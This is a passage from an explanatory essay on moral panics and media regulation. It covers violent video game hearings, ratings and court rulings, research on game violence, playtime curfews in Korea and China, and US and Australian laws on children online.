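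Other countries had the same tapes. Petley observes that every other member of the European Union except Ireland coped with home video without wholesale state censorship, so Britain could have chosen differently. This doesn't show that the Act was useless, because Petley does not compare trends in youth violence between Britain and those countries. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since many other things affect crime.

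The Act also covers only tapes, discs and similar physical products, a limit that Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, raised in the 2010 debate, so it does not apply to streaming. Netflix and Prime Video carry BBFC ratings because the board has worked with streaming services voluntarily since 2008, according to Advanced Television's *Survey*. Ministers abandoned a roughly similar voluntary arrangement after eleven weeks in 1983. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has been preparing a code for video-on-demand services.

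## Violent video games: did research or the courts settle it?

British ministers gave the video distributors' voluntary scheme eleven weeks. Ten years later, American senators gave video game makers most of a year to write their own rules, and the industry set up a ratings board that still operates. From 2000 onwards, cities and states passed laws anyway. Federal courts struck them down one after another, largely because no state could prove that violent games harm children. Psychologists were still arguing about whether they do in 2025.

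### The hearing on *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*

On 9 December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl opened a joint hearing on video games, and Lieberman played scenes from *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*. In Sega's version of *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game, the winner could tear out the loser's heart or pull off his head with the spine attached. Nintendo's version left out the blood and the beheadings. *Night Trap* used filmed actors to show hooded men draining the blood of young women in a sorority house.

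According to the edited transcript in *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021), there was nearly one murder for every 10,000 Americans in 1993, after more than a decade of rising violence. Sega Saturn Shiro's *Former U.S. Sen. Byron Dorgan on the Night Trap Hearing* (2026) describes how politicians took up gun control while some people also blamed violent entertainment. Lieberman and Kohl did both, and had just helped pass a bill to keep handguns from minors. Lieberman mentioned two crimes from that week's news, the abduction and killing of a young girl and a mass shooting on a commuter train, but did not suggest that either killer had played violent video games.

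The senators were careless about the evidence. Senator Byron Dorgan called *Night Trap* "an effort to trap and kill women", though the player's task is to protect them. He also compared people who doubted the harm to those who still denied that cigarettes cause cancer. Kohl argued that the industry's offer to rate its games showed that the games could hurt children, though it mainly showed that the companies feared legislation.

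Their own witness, Parker Page, who ran an advocacy group on children's television, was more cautious. He called the research on television violence conclusive but said the case against games was "not nearly so clear-cut". Researchers had published only a handful of studies, and the experiments used crude, cartoon-like games from the early 1980s. Eugene Provenzo, a professor of education, had found that 40 of the 47 most popular games had violence as their main theme. His finding was good evidence about the content of the games, but it did not measure their effects on players.

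### A bill designed to be dropped

In February 1994 the three senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (1994), which would have created a five-member federal commission to spend a year helping the industry develop a voluntary warning system. The commission could then have ordered manufacturers and sellers to tell buyers about violence and sex in their games, but it could not have banned a game or restricted its sale. It would have closed 90 days after reporting that the voluntary system was good enough, or at the end of 1996 at the latest. The bill would also have exempted rival companies from antitrust law so they could agree on common labels, but the exemption did not cover boycotts, which had made the Comics Code effective.

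The Roanoke Times reported that the senators had said they would withdraw their plan if game makers policed themselves. By July, 12 large manufacturers, including Sega and Nintendo, had responded by forming a trade association and setting up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Its ratings had five categories, from "Early Childhood" to "Adults Only", with short phrases about violence, sex or bad language, according to Supermarket News' *rating system gets 2 senators votes*. Three reviewers would judge each game from storyboards or videotapes. Wal-Mart, the largest American retailer, promised to promote the ratings. Lieberman now confirmed that the senators would withdraw their plan once the ratings were in place.

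Computer software makers proposed a separate rating system, with a picture of a bomb to indicate violence, because they did not want console manufacturers to control the body that rated their products. The senators thought two systems would confuse parents. The ESRB's ratings became the standard.

The ESRB told parents what was in a game but did not limit its contents, whereas the Comics Code had restricted what artists could draw. Ratings may have made violent games easier to sell. Nintendo had kept the blood out of the first *Mortal Kombat* but allowed it in the sequel, released in autumn 1994.

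### Did the shops obey the ratings?

A rating of M, for "Mature", means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over, but no law required shops to check buyers' ages. The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, says in its *FTC Survey* that the first official test of the ratings came after the shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado in April 1999. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games.

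| Year of survey | Children able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

For its first six years, the system informed parents but hardly restricted children. Retailers then began to check ages more often. Cashiers asked the child's age in 15 per cent of attempts in 2000 and 50 per cent in 2005. The FTC (2009) told Congress that most of the big chains had joined a council whose members accepted two undercover audits a year. Sales still varied by chain. The FTC (2008) found that GameStop, a specialist chain, sold to only 6 per cent of the children, while Hollywood Video sold to 40 per cent.

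Other industries with voluntary ratings did worse. The FTC reported that in 2012, 24 per cent of the children could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, 30 per cent could buy an R-rated DVD and 47 per cent could buy a CD with a warning about explicit lyrics. The game shops improved most while legislators were threatening them, which suggests that the threat helped, though publicity from the surveys may also have contributed. For games, the surveys covered only packaged copies sold in shops, so they did not measure what children downloaded, borrowed or played on an older sibling's account.

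### Nine laws and nine defeats

The two students who carried out the Columbine murders were keen players of the shooting game *Doom*, as were millions of other teenagers. Local and state legislators began to restrict the sale of violent games to minors. Trade associations of game publishers, arcade companies or video retailers challenged each restriction in court, and the Entertainment Software Association's *Essential Facts About Video Games and Court Rulings* lists the results.

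| Place | What the law restricted | Rulings against it | Legal fees awarded to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | Violent arcade games | 2001 | $318,000 |
| St Louis County | Violent games | 2003 | $180,000 |
| Washington | Games with violence against police officers | 2004 | $344,000 |
| Illinois | Violent games and sexually explicit games | 2005, 2006 | $544,550 |
| Michigan | Violent games | 2006 | $182,000 |
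| Minnesota | Purchase or rental by minors of games rated M or "Adults Only" | 2006, 2008 | $65,000 |
| Louisiana | Violent games | 2006 | $91,900 |
| Oklahoma | Violent games | 2007 | $56,367 |
| California | Violent games | 2007, 2009, 2011 | $282,794 before the Supreme Court stage |

The judges gave similar reasons. Richard Posner, in the Indianapolis case, observed that the studies did not show that games had ever caused anyone to act violently, as opposed to feeling aggressive. The Illinois judge thought researchers had not ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, that aggressive people like violent games. An appeals court found the Illinois law on sexual content so broad that it might cover *God of War*, which the judges described as essentially an interactive version of the *Odyssey*. The Minnesota court refused to let the state write the ESRB's ratings into law, because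 a legislature cannot let a private body decide which speech is illegal.

American courts can order a government that violates constitutional rights to pay the winning side's legal fees. *Victories over Video-Game Laws Yield Fee Awards* (Bronstad, 2007) reported a total of $1.5 million by January 2007, and the awards in the table add up to about $2.06 million. After winning in the Supreme Court, the industry asked California for a further $1.1 million (*ESA wants $1.1 million reimbursement from California for SCOTUS battle*, Engadget, 2011).

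These sums are small for a state, and the legislators who voted for the laws did not pay them. In Louisiana, Judge James Brady wrote that he was "dumbfounded" that taxpayers had to pay for a statute that committees, both chambers and the governor's office, all of which had lawyers, had approved after courts rejected several like it. Legislators who vote to protect children get credit at once, while the court's ruling comes a year or more later and is against the state, not against them.

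### How the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny

In June 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 2005 California law by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The law set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a "violent video game" to a minor. It covered games in which the player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, and which, as a whole, appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and lacked serious value for minors.

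California had copied this wording from obscenity law. In 1968 the Court had let New York ban shops from selling minors sexual magazines that adults could buy, and California wanted to treat violence the same way. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, rejected the argument. He said that a government may not restrict speech because of its content, except for a few kinds of speech that American law has never protected, and that violence is not one of them. He noted that children's books are full of violence. Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven, and the doves in *Cinderella* peck out the stepsisters' eyes. He added that critics had made similar accusations against dime novels, films, radio and comic books, and cited Wertham's 1954 testimony.

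Games were therefore ordinary protected speech, and the law had to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply. The state had to show that there was an actual problem serious enough to count as a compelling interest, and that the restriction was necessary and narrowly drawn to solve it.

California failed at the start because it admitted it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that a legislature could reasonably predict such a link from competing studies. Scalia replied that courts allow such predictions only for laws that apply regardless of what the speaker says. When a law targets content, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

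Scalia thought California's proof was worse than ambiguous. The state relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson, which every court that had considered it had rejected. Scalia quoted the lower court's finding that nearly all of the research was based on correlation. He also thought the measured effects were trivial. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that violent games had about the same effect as violence on television, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and from a picture of a gun.

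That testimony also meant the law was too narrow for its purpose, because a state worried about harm to children has no reason to single out games if cartoons do the same harm. The law also let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the same games, which Scalia thought was an odd way to treat a dangerous product. If the aim was to help parents, though, the law was too broad, because it also covered children whose parents did not mind the games.

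Finally, the ESRB, the voluntary ratings scheme of 1994, had become the industry's best defence against legislation because it already kept most children from buying M-rated games without restricting speech. The FTC found that 20 per cent of children could still buy them, but Scalia noted that about 18 per cent of retailers sold alcohol to minors, even though that is a crime.

### The justices who were less sure

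Seven justices voted against the law, but only four joined Scalia's opinion and its view of the evidence. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have struck it down only because it was vague. He argued that shopkeepers had to guess what a "deviant or morbid interest" in violence was, and that Americans have a more or less settled standard for sex in entertainment but not for violence. He thought a better-drafted law might survive.

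Alito also thought games might really be different from books. He compared a reader of *Crime and Punishment*, in which Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker with an axe, with a future player who decides to kill her, swings the axe with his own arms and hears it land. He warned that the Court was demanding evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable", and that shops might stop enforcing the ratings once the threat of regulation had gone. The FTC's 2012 survey provides some evidence on the second point. About a year after the ruling, the share of children who could buy an M-rated game was still 13 per cent.

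Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on historical grounds. He argued that the generation that wrote the First Amendment gave parents such complete authority over children that it would not have recognised a right to speak to minors without going through their parents.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent dealt more directly with the research. He accepted strict scrutiny but thought the law passed it, because it only stopped a child from buying an extremely violent game without help from an adult. He cited experiments and studies that followed children over time, and did not accept that the evidence was merely correlational. He admitted he lacked the expertise to say who was right. But medical and psychological associations had reviewed the research and found a risk, and he would have deferred to a legislature that agreed with them. He also asked what sense it made to let a state stop a 13-year-old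 from buying a picture of a nude woman but not a game in which the player tortures and kills a woman. The Court kept that distinction in 2025, when it applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny to age checks on pornography sites.

In *Supreme Court Affirms Invalidation of California Restrictions on Violent Video Games*, Corn-Revere (2011), whose firm had filed a brief on the industry's side, expected the ruling to end state and local attempts to regulate violent games. It has largely done so for game sales. The ruling left open whether the games do harm. "Perhaps they do present a problem," Scalia wrote. But the Court required the state to prove harm, so a medium with a real but hard-to-measure effect would be protected as easily as a harmless one.

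### What the laboratory experiments measured

Scalia's description of the research was not quite fair, because many of the studies were experiments. Researchers randomly assigned people to play a violent or non-violent game for a short time, then measured their aggression. Random assignment keeps the results from being skewed by aggressive people choosing violent games. But aggression is hard to measure in these experiments, because researchers can't let the players hit one another.

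The most common method is the competitive reaction time task. The player races an opponent, who usually does not exist, to press a button, and the winner can punish the loser with a blast of noise. Researchers treat louder or longer blasts as a sign of aggression, but they can combine volume and length across the game's many rounds in many ways. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) cites a count of more than 155 ways of scoring the task across more than 125 papers.

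That freedom makes false results more likely. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A team that tried 20 unrelated ways of scoring data with no real effect would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Real scoring methods overlap, so the true chance is lower but still well above 5 per cent.

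Violent games may also be harder or more competitive than the peaceful games in the same experiment, so players may act aggressively because they are frustrated rather than because the game was violent. Hilgard (2019), in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, tested violence and difficulty separately and found no effect of either on aggressive behaviour.

### The meta-analysis and its reanalysis

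In 2010 Anderson and colleagues published *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. It was the best evidence California's side had, and Breyer quoted its conclusion that violent games were "a causal risk factor for long-term harmful outcomes".

Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed the same data for publication bias in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*. Journals prefer positive results, so a small experiment that finds nothing may go unpublished, while one that finds a large effect by luck is published. One sign of this bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. The 2010 paper had checked for it with a single method of doubtful reliability. Using newer methods, the reanalysis found that bias had caused the effects of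 short play on aggressive feelings and behaviour in experiments to be "badly overestimated", in the words of the conference summary, *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*. The problem was especially bad among the studies that Anderson's team had rated as following best practices.

Hilgard wrote on the blog Crystal Prison Zone (2017) that a sound experiment would need 960 participants if one of the corrected estimates was right. Four out of five of the "best-practices" experiments had fewer than 140. Anderson, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman replied with other corrections. They conceded that selective publishing seemed to have damaged knowledge of the subject, but thought the effects had probably been only modestly overstated.

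In the surveys covered by the 2017 reanalysis, people who reported playing violent games more also reported more aggression, and correcting for bias made little difference to the strength of that link.

### How large is the link?

Researchers usually express such a link as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. One way to interpret *r* is to split a large group of teenagers in half by how much they play violent games, and separately in half by how aggressive they are. If games and aggression were unrelated, 50 per cent of the heavier players would be in the more aggressive half. The table shows roughly what that share would be at each published value of *r*.

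| Evidence | *r* | Heavier players in the more aggressive half | Lighter players in the more aggressive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys in the 2010 meta-analysis | 0.21 | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Long-term studies, Prescott and colleagues | 0.078 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Long-term studies, Drummond and colleagues | 0.059 | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| The same, studies with more best practices | 0.012 | 50.6% | 49.4% |
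| British teenagers, Przybylski and Weinstein | 0.01 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Surveys produce the largest figure, but they measure play and aggression at the same time, so they cannot show whether games make children aggressive or aggressive children like such games. Long-term studies follow the same children to test whether earlier play predicts later aggression, after adjusting for their initial aggression. In an earlier meta-analysis of these studies, Prescott and colleagues found an effect of 0.078, which they considered meaningful.

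Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059 between aggressive game play and later aggression. They had announced beforehand that they would treat anything under 0.10 as too small to matter. One reviewer proposed a threshold of 0.04, which would have made the result count as an effect, and another proposed 0.2. The correlation did not grow over longer periods, although it should if harm accumulates. It was 0.114 in papers that cited no contrary research and 0.032 in papers that did, which suggests that researchers' expectations influenced the results.

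Przybylski and Weinstein tried to remove that influence. They used a registered report, submitting their method to a journal for review before collecting data, so they could not choose a convenient measure afterwards. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. An assistant who did not know the purpose of the study looked up the official ratings of the games the teenagers played, and a parent or carer rated each teenager's behaviour over the past month, including fights and bullying. The link between violent games and this behaviour was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10.

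The link between violent games and aggression was 0.078 before any adjustment, and 0.01 after the researchers adjusted for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers said they were. If violent games make people more aggressive in general, the second adjustment would have removed some of the effect the researchers were looking for. But even the unadjusted figure is well under half of the 0.21 they expected from older surveys. They also acknowledge that a survey at one moment cannot show whether effects build up, and that they had to rely on teenagers' reports of their hours because the companies hold the actual records.

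### What happened to crime

None of these studies measured crime. Economists have studied it through natural experiments, in which something outside the researchers' control changes how much violent entertainment people see. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared assaults in the United States on days when violent films drew large audiences with assaults on days when they did not. For every extra million people who watched a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent that evening and by more after midnight. They think the films attracted violent young men who would otherwise have been out drinking. They saw no rise in crime over the next three weeks, but their method could not detect effects over years.

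In *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (2016), Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward used weekly game sales in a similar way and found no rise in violent crime after violent games sold well. A violent game could make someone slightly more irritable for a few minutes, as laboratory researchers claim, and also keep that person at home for the evening. A legislature concerned about assaults needs to know the combined effect, which laboratory experiments cannot measure.

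### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The professional associations Breyer relied on have become more careful. In 2015, an American Psychological Association task force linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* reports that many scholars still objected to the task force's confident language. In 2020 the association revised its position, keeping the link with milder behaviour, such as yelling and pushing, but warning against blaming games for violence.

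Research has continued without producing agreement. In 2025, *Violent or competitive?* reported that violent content was the main driver of teenagers' aggressive behaviour online, while *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* found no sign that regular consumers of violent media read faces differently. A review, *Kill the Enemy*, calls the evidence inconclusive, and a study of Chinese pupils, *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, calls the question of cause "complex and contentious".

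The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, which supports the existence of an effect, says that the typical effect "is not large". *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games* argues that the rival summaries conflict partly because each reports a single average and whether it is statistically significant. The research shows that a large effect on ordinary teenagers is very unlikely. It cannot rule out a tiny one, because at *r* = 0.05 a real effect looks much like the error that imperfect questionnaires produce, and it provides little evidence about the rare child who is already violent.

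*Teaching us to fear* argues that the panic caused some of the confusion by setting off politically motivated funding for research into why games were a menace. That fits Orben's account of politicians who hand a problem to scientists, as does the timing. The strongest summary of the evidence for harm came out in 2010, just before the ruling, and the reanalysis that weakened it followed six years after the ruling. If Breyer's view had prevailed, California would have kept a law based partly on estimates that later shrank.

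### Laws on playing time

South Korea and China worried less about violence than about the hours children spent on games. Their governments could impose limits that American courts would probably have rejected, so the laws took effect and researchers could study whether the limits worked.

From November 2011, South Korea required companies to block children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Supporters said children were losing sleep and becoming addicted. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2014. Children could evade it by logging in with a parent's identity number, and it did not apply to most smartphone games, where many players were moving. Jiyun Choi and colleagues (2018) studied national surveys of Korean teenagers and found that internet use dipped after the law took effect, then climbed again. But the surveys recorded all time online and could not isolate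 gaming after midnight.

The law also had an unintended effect. In 2021 Microsoft changed the accounts for *Minecraft*, a building game popular with young children. Its system could not block only under-16s at night, so Korean players had to be adults. The government announced the law's repeal that August, and the law ended on 1 January 2022. Parents could still ask companies to block their child's account at chosen hours, under a separate existing scheme.

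China went further. From November 2019 it limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between ten at night and eight in the morning. In August 2021 it allowed them to play only from eight to nine in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies had to check players' real names against official records.

David Zendle and colleagues tested China's 2019 playtime rule using records of actual play instead of teenagers' estimates of how long they played (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). The data came from Unity, whose software runs inside many games, and covered more than seven billion hours of play on over two billion accounts. After the rule took effect, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before.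 The researchers had decided in advance to ignore any change smaller than a doubling, so they did not call this a real increase. They found no sign of the reduction the government wanted.

The records did not include the players' ages. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players, stopping all of them would have cut heavy play by only a fifth, and a rise among adults in the same weeks could have hidden the drop. The study also covered only games that used Unity's software, and it ended before the much stricter rule of 2021. In 2022 a Chinese industry body reported that more than three-quarters of minors played for less than three hours a week, but its members are the companies that have to obey the rule. The companies' login records would show how much registered minors play, but not how many children play on someone else's account, such as a grandparent's.

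## Children online: which laws survived and what did they do?

China's playtime rule depended on companies checking every player's real name. American legislators who wanted to keep children away from online pornography in the 1990s had no such system and also had to satisfy the First Amendment. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to show children indecent material on the internet, but judges blocked the ban before prosecutors could use it. A short passage in the same statute is still in force and protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

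### A student's statistic on the cover of *Time*

Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed the ban in early 1995, and the Senate adopted it in mid-June, 84 to 16. About two weeks later, *Time* published the cover story "On a Screen Near You: Cyberporn". The story relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm reported that 83.5 per cent of the images on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, were pornographic, according to The Ethical Spectacle's *The Barnum of Cyberporn*.

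The figure described a small part of the internet. *Time*'s own article said that pornographic images made up about 3 per cent of Usenet messages and that Usenet carried 11.5 per cent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.35 per cent, close to the estimate of half of one per cent quoted in *Census and Property*. According to Poynter (2015), much of Rimm's other data came from private bulletin boards that sold pornography to adults by credit card and that children could not easily reach. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared the study to surveying adult bookshops in Times Square and applying the results to an ordinary bookshop chain.

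*Time* had heard the objections before it went to press. According to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had criticised Rimm's methods to the reporter, and Godwin had pointed out that the *Georgetown Law Journal*, which published the study, did not use peer review. The reporter, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), admits in *Finding Marty Rimm* that he sensed the problem but was too afraid of losing the cover to deal with it.

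Online critics refuted the story within weeks, and by August Rimm had lost his place on a witness list, according to CMC Magazine (1995). By comparison, researchers took almost sixty years to show that Wertham had altered the cases he used against comics. The refutation did not stop the ban. Senator Charles Grassley entered the study in the *Congressional Record*, Exon cited its figures on the Senate floor, and President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. The Senate had voted before the cover appeared, so the study probably added publicity to a ban that already had enough votes, much as the "four in ten" figure did for Britain's video law.

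Rimm had influenced a debate about young people before. In 1983, he published a survey in which 64 per cent of students at his Atlantic City high school said they had gambled in the casinos. Elmer-DeWitt writes that casino operators objected to flaws in the survey, but New Jersey still raised its gambling age from 18 to 21. Few people would now call that law a mistake, so weak evidence can accompany a reasonable law.

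### Why the ban fell and the library filters stayed

The Communications Decency Act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down both provisions. Two of the nine justices would have kept them for cases where the sender knew that every recipient was a minor.

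Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, thought the law's wording was so vague that it might cover a serious discussion of birth control. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so the only safe choice was to remove the material for everyone, including adults with a right to see it. He expected that parents would soon have filtering software, which would restrict much less speech.

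Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act. It covered only commercial websites and used a narrower definition, "harmful to minors", adapted from a test the Court had already accepted for shops. Judges blocked it before it took effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep it blocked, because filters might work better and could also stop foreign pornography, which an American criminal law could hardly reach. The Court refused the government's last appeal in 2009, and nobody enforced the law.

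Another 1998 law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, is still in force. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. It avoided the constitutional problem because it regulates data collection rather than publishing. Most social networks responded by setting a minimum age of 13, which many younger children got around by entering a false date of birth.

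Congress next tried to restrict online pornography by attaching conditions to federal funding. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires public libraries and schools that accept certain federal subsidies to install filters. The Supreme Court upheld it for libraries in 2003 by six votes to three. Several justices stressed that an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. Libraries could also refuse the subsidy, an option that publishers facing prison under the 1996 ban did not have. The filters block some harmless pages, miss some pornographic ones, and don't cover a child's own phone.

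### How Section 230 outlived its companion

In 1995 a New York court allowed a brokerage firm to sue Prodigy, an online service, over an anonymous user's post. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed offensive messages. A service that removed nothing would have been safer from such lawsuits, so the ruling discouraged companies from removing offensive posts. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to reverse the ruling. Congress put the amendment, now known as Section 230, in the same part of the 1996 telecommunications law as Exon's ban.

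Under Section 230, a website is not the publisher of what its users post, and sites that remove objectionable material in good faith are also protected. The American Civil Liberties Union had no reason to challenge it, because it restricted nobody's speech. When the Court struck down the ban, it could leave the rest of the statute in force. Lower courts then read the protection broadly, and the companies that grew under it came to defend it.

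Cox and Wyden hoped that companies would protect children voluntarily if moderation carried no legal risk. Section 230 allowed this but did not require it, and it gave the same protection to companies that did very little. Its exceptions included one for federal criminal law, which became important when Congress returned to the subject in 2018.

### Why the Court accepted age checks in 2025

A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, for example from government identification, if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, was the only member of the 1997 Court still serving, and he had joined Stevens's opinion striking down the earlier ban.

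Thomas reasoned that states have long been able to keep such material from children, and that the power to set an age limit includes the power to require proof of age. Adults could still see everything once they had proved their age, so he considered the burden on them incidental. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdened adults because of what they wanted to see and should face strict scrutiny, the test that California failed in the violent games case. She thought the law might pass that test.

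The 1997 ruling was a poor guide to this result because the Texas law was different. Exon's ban covered anything "indecent" anywhere online and offered age checks only as a defence against prosecution. The Texas law applied to sites that specialise in pornography and told them how to comply. Checking ages online had also become practical by then, and children could use the internet on their phones.

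Evidence of harm had little effect on either decision. Texas had to prove less about pornography than California did about violent games, because American law already treats some sexual material as unprotected speech when the audience is under 18.

The Texas law's effect on children is less clear. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, blocked visitors from Texas rather than check their ages. Those visitors could still hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or use sites that ignore the law.

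### Backpage and the law of 2018

The first major cut to Section 230 came from the case of Backpage, a classified advertising site, in which the victims were real and the company's conduct was well documented. In 2010 Craigslist, the leading American site for paid sex advertisements, removed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to its rival Backpage, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

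Three young women sued Backpage, saying that traffickers had sold them through the site when they were minors. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, ruling that Section 230 protected the site even if it had arranged its rules to suit traffickers. In January 2017 a Senate investigation reported that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a child was for sale and then published the advertisements.

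Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with a maximum sentence of 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contributes to sex trafficking. FOSTA also removed Section 230's protection against some state prosecutions and some civil suits by trafficking victims.

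President Trump signed FOSTA on 11 April 2018. Federal agents had seized Backpage five days earlier under existing laws. Senator John McCain, who co-sponsored the legislation, had said that the old law, Section 230, protected Backpage from liability, which The New Republic calls untrue. McCain was partly right, because Section 230 did protect Backpage from the women's lawsuit, though it never restrained federal prosecutors.

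### One prosecution in three years

Between 2014 and 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled sites for paid sex. Only one, brought in June 2020, charged the new crime that FOSTA created. Prosecutors mostly relied on racketeering and money-laundering laws. By March 2021 they had not sought restitution for any victim under the new section, and a court had dismissed the only civil claim that cited it. Officials told GAO that the law was new and that older laws had worked well.

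The market had changed, but GAO could not separate the effect of FOSTA from that of the Backpage seizure, because the two happened in the same week. Many sites moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers scattered among smaller sites and social media, and investigators found it harder to gather evidence. Users had also moved to other sites after Craigslist withdrew from the market in 2010.

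Sex workers had warned that they would lose the means to screen clients and work indoors, and Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) treats the audit as support for critics of the law. In Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf's survey of sex workers, *Erased* (2020), most of those who worked online said they had become less financially secure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Blunt and Wolf worked with a sex workers' advocacy group and did not have a random sample, and they also had difficulty separating the effects of FOSTA from those of Backpage's closure. Still, people who depended on these sites were well placed to notice the effects of losing them.

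Supporters can reply that a law may act as a deterrent even if it leads to few prosecutions. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements before FOSTA was signed, which shows how seriously companies took it. Gretta Goodwin, a director at GAO, told Filter that it "may be premature" to call the law useless after three years. She also mentioned its longer sentences, since money-laundering and racketeering charges carry between five and 20 years. But if the law drives sites overseas, American police may have less evidence than before.

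The owner of the site in the 2020 case pleaded guilty and was sentenced to about eight years. Courts have since read FOSTA narrowly. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against victims suing Reddit, holding that they had to show the site itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking. In 2023 another court upheld the new crime after reading it to cover only aiding and abetting prostitution, not discussing or defending it. The same year, a third court let a trafficking victim sue Salesforce, a software company that had worked for Backpage. FOSTA has survived, and its clearest use may be in lawsuits like the one against Salesforce.

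### How Australia set a minimum age of 16

Australia's law followed the deaths of several teenagers and a 2024 campaign by News Corp's Australian papers called "Let Them Be Kids". Bereaved parents took their case to politicians. One father's 17-year-old son had killed himself after an adult blackmailed him over an intimate picture. The boy was older than the age limit Parliament chose, so the law would not have closed his account, but cases like his can still help to pass such a law, as with the video nasties.

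The government also commissioned a study, which found that 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal. About 70 per cent of them had seen harmful content, and about 14 per cent had experienced behaviour resembling grooming. These figures don't measure how much better off children would be without accounts.

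Researchers still disagree about whether social media has made teenagers mentally ill. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others point out that depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose in many countries as smartphones spread in the early 2010s. They add that a child can't escape the harm by logging off while every friend stays on, so comparing heavy and light users may miss much of the damage. Skeptics reply that unhappy teenagers may simply use social media more, and that other things changed in the same years. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews have found only small associations, but accept that social comparison and unsuitable content could harm young adolescents. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that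 the amount of screen time explains less than the child's vulnerability and the kind of content. A small average effect could still include serious harm to some children and benefits to others.

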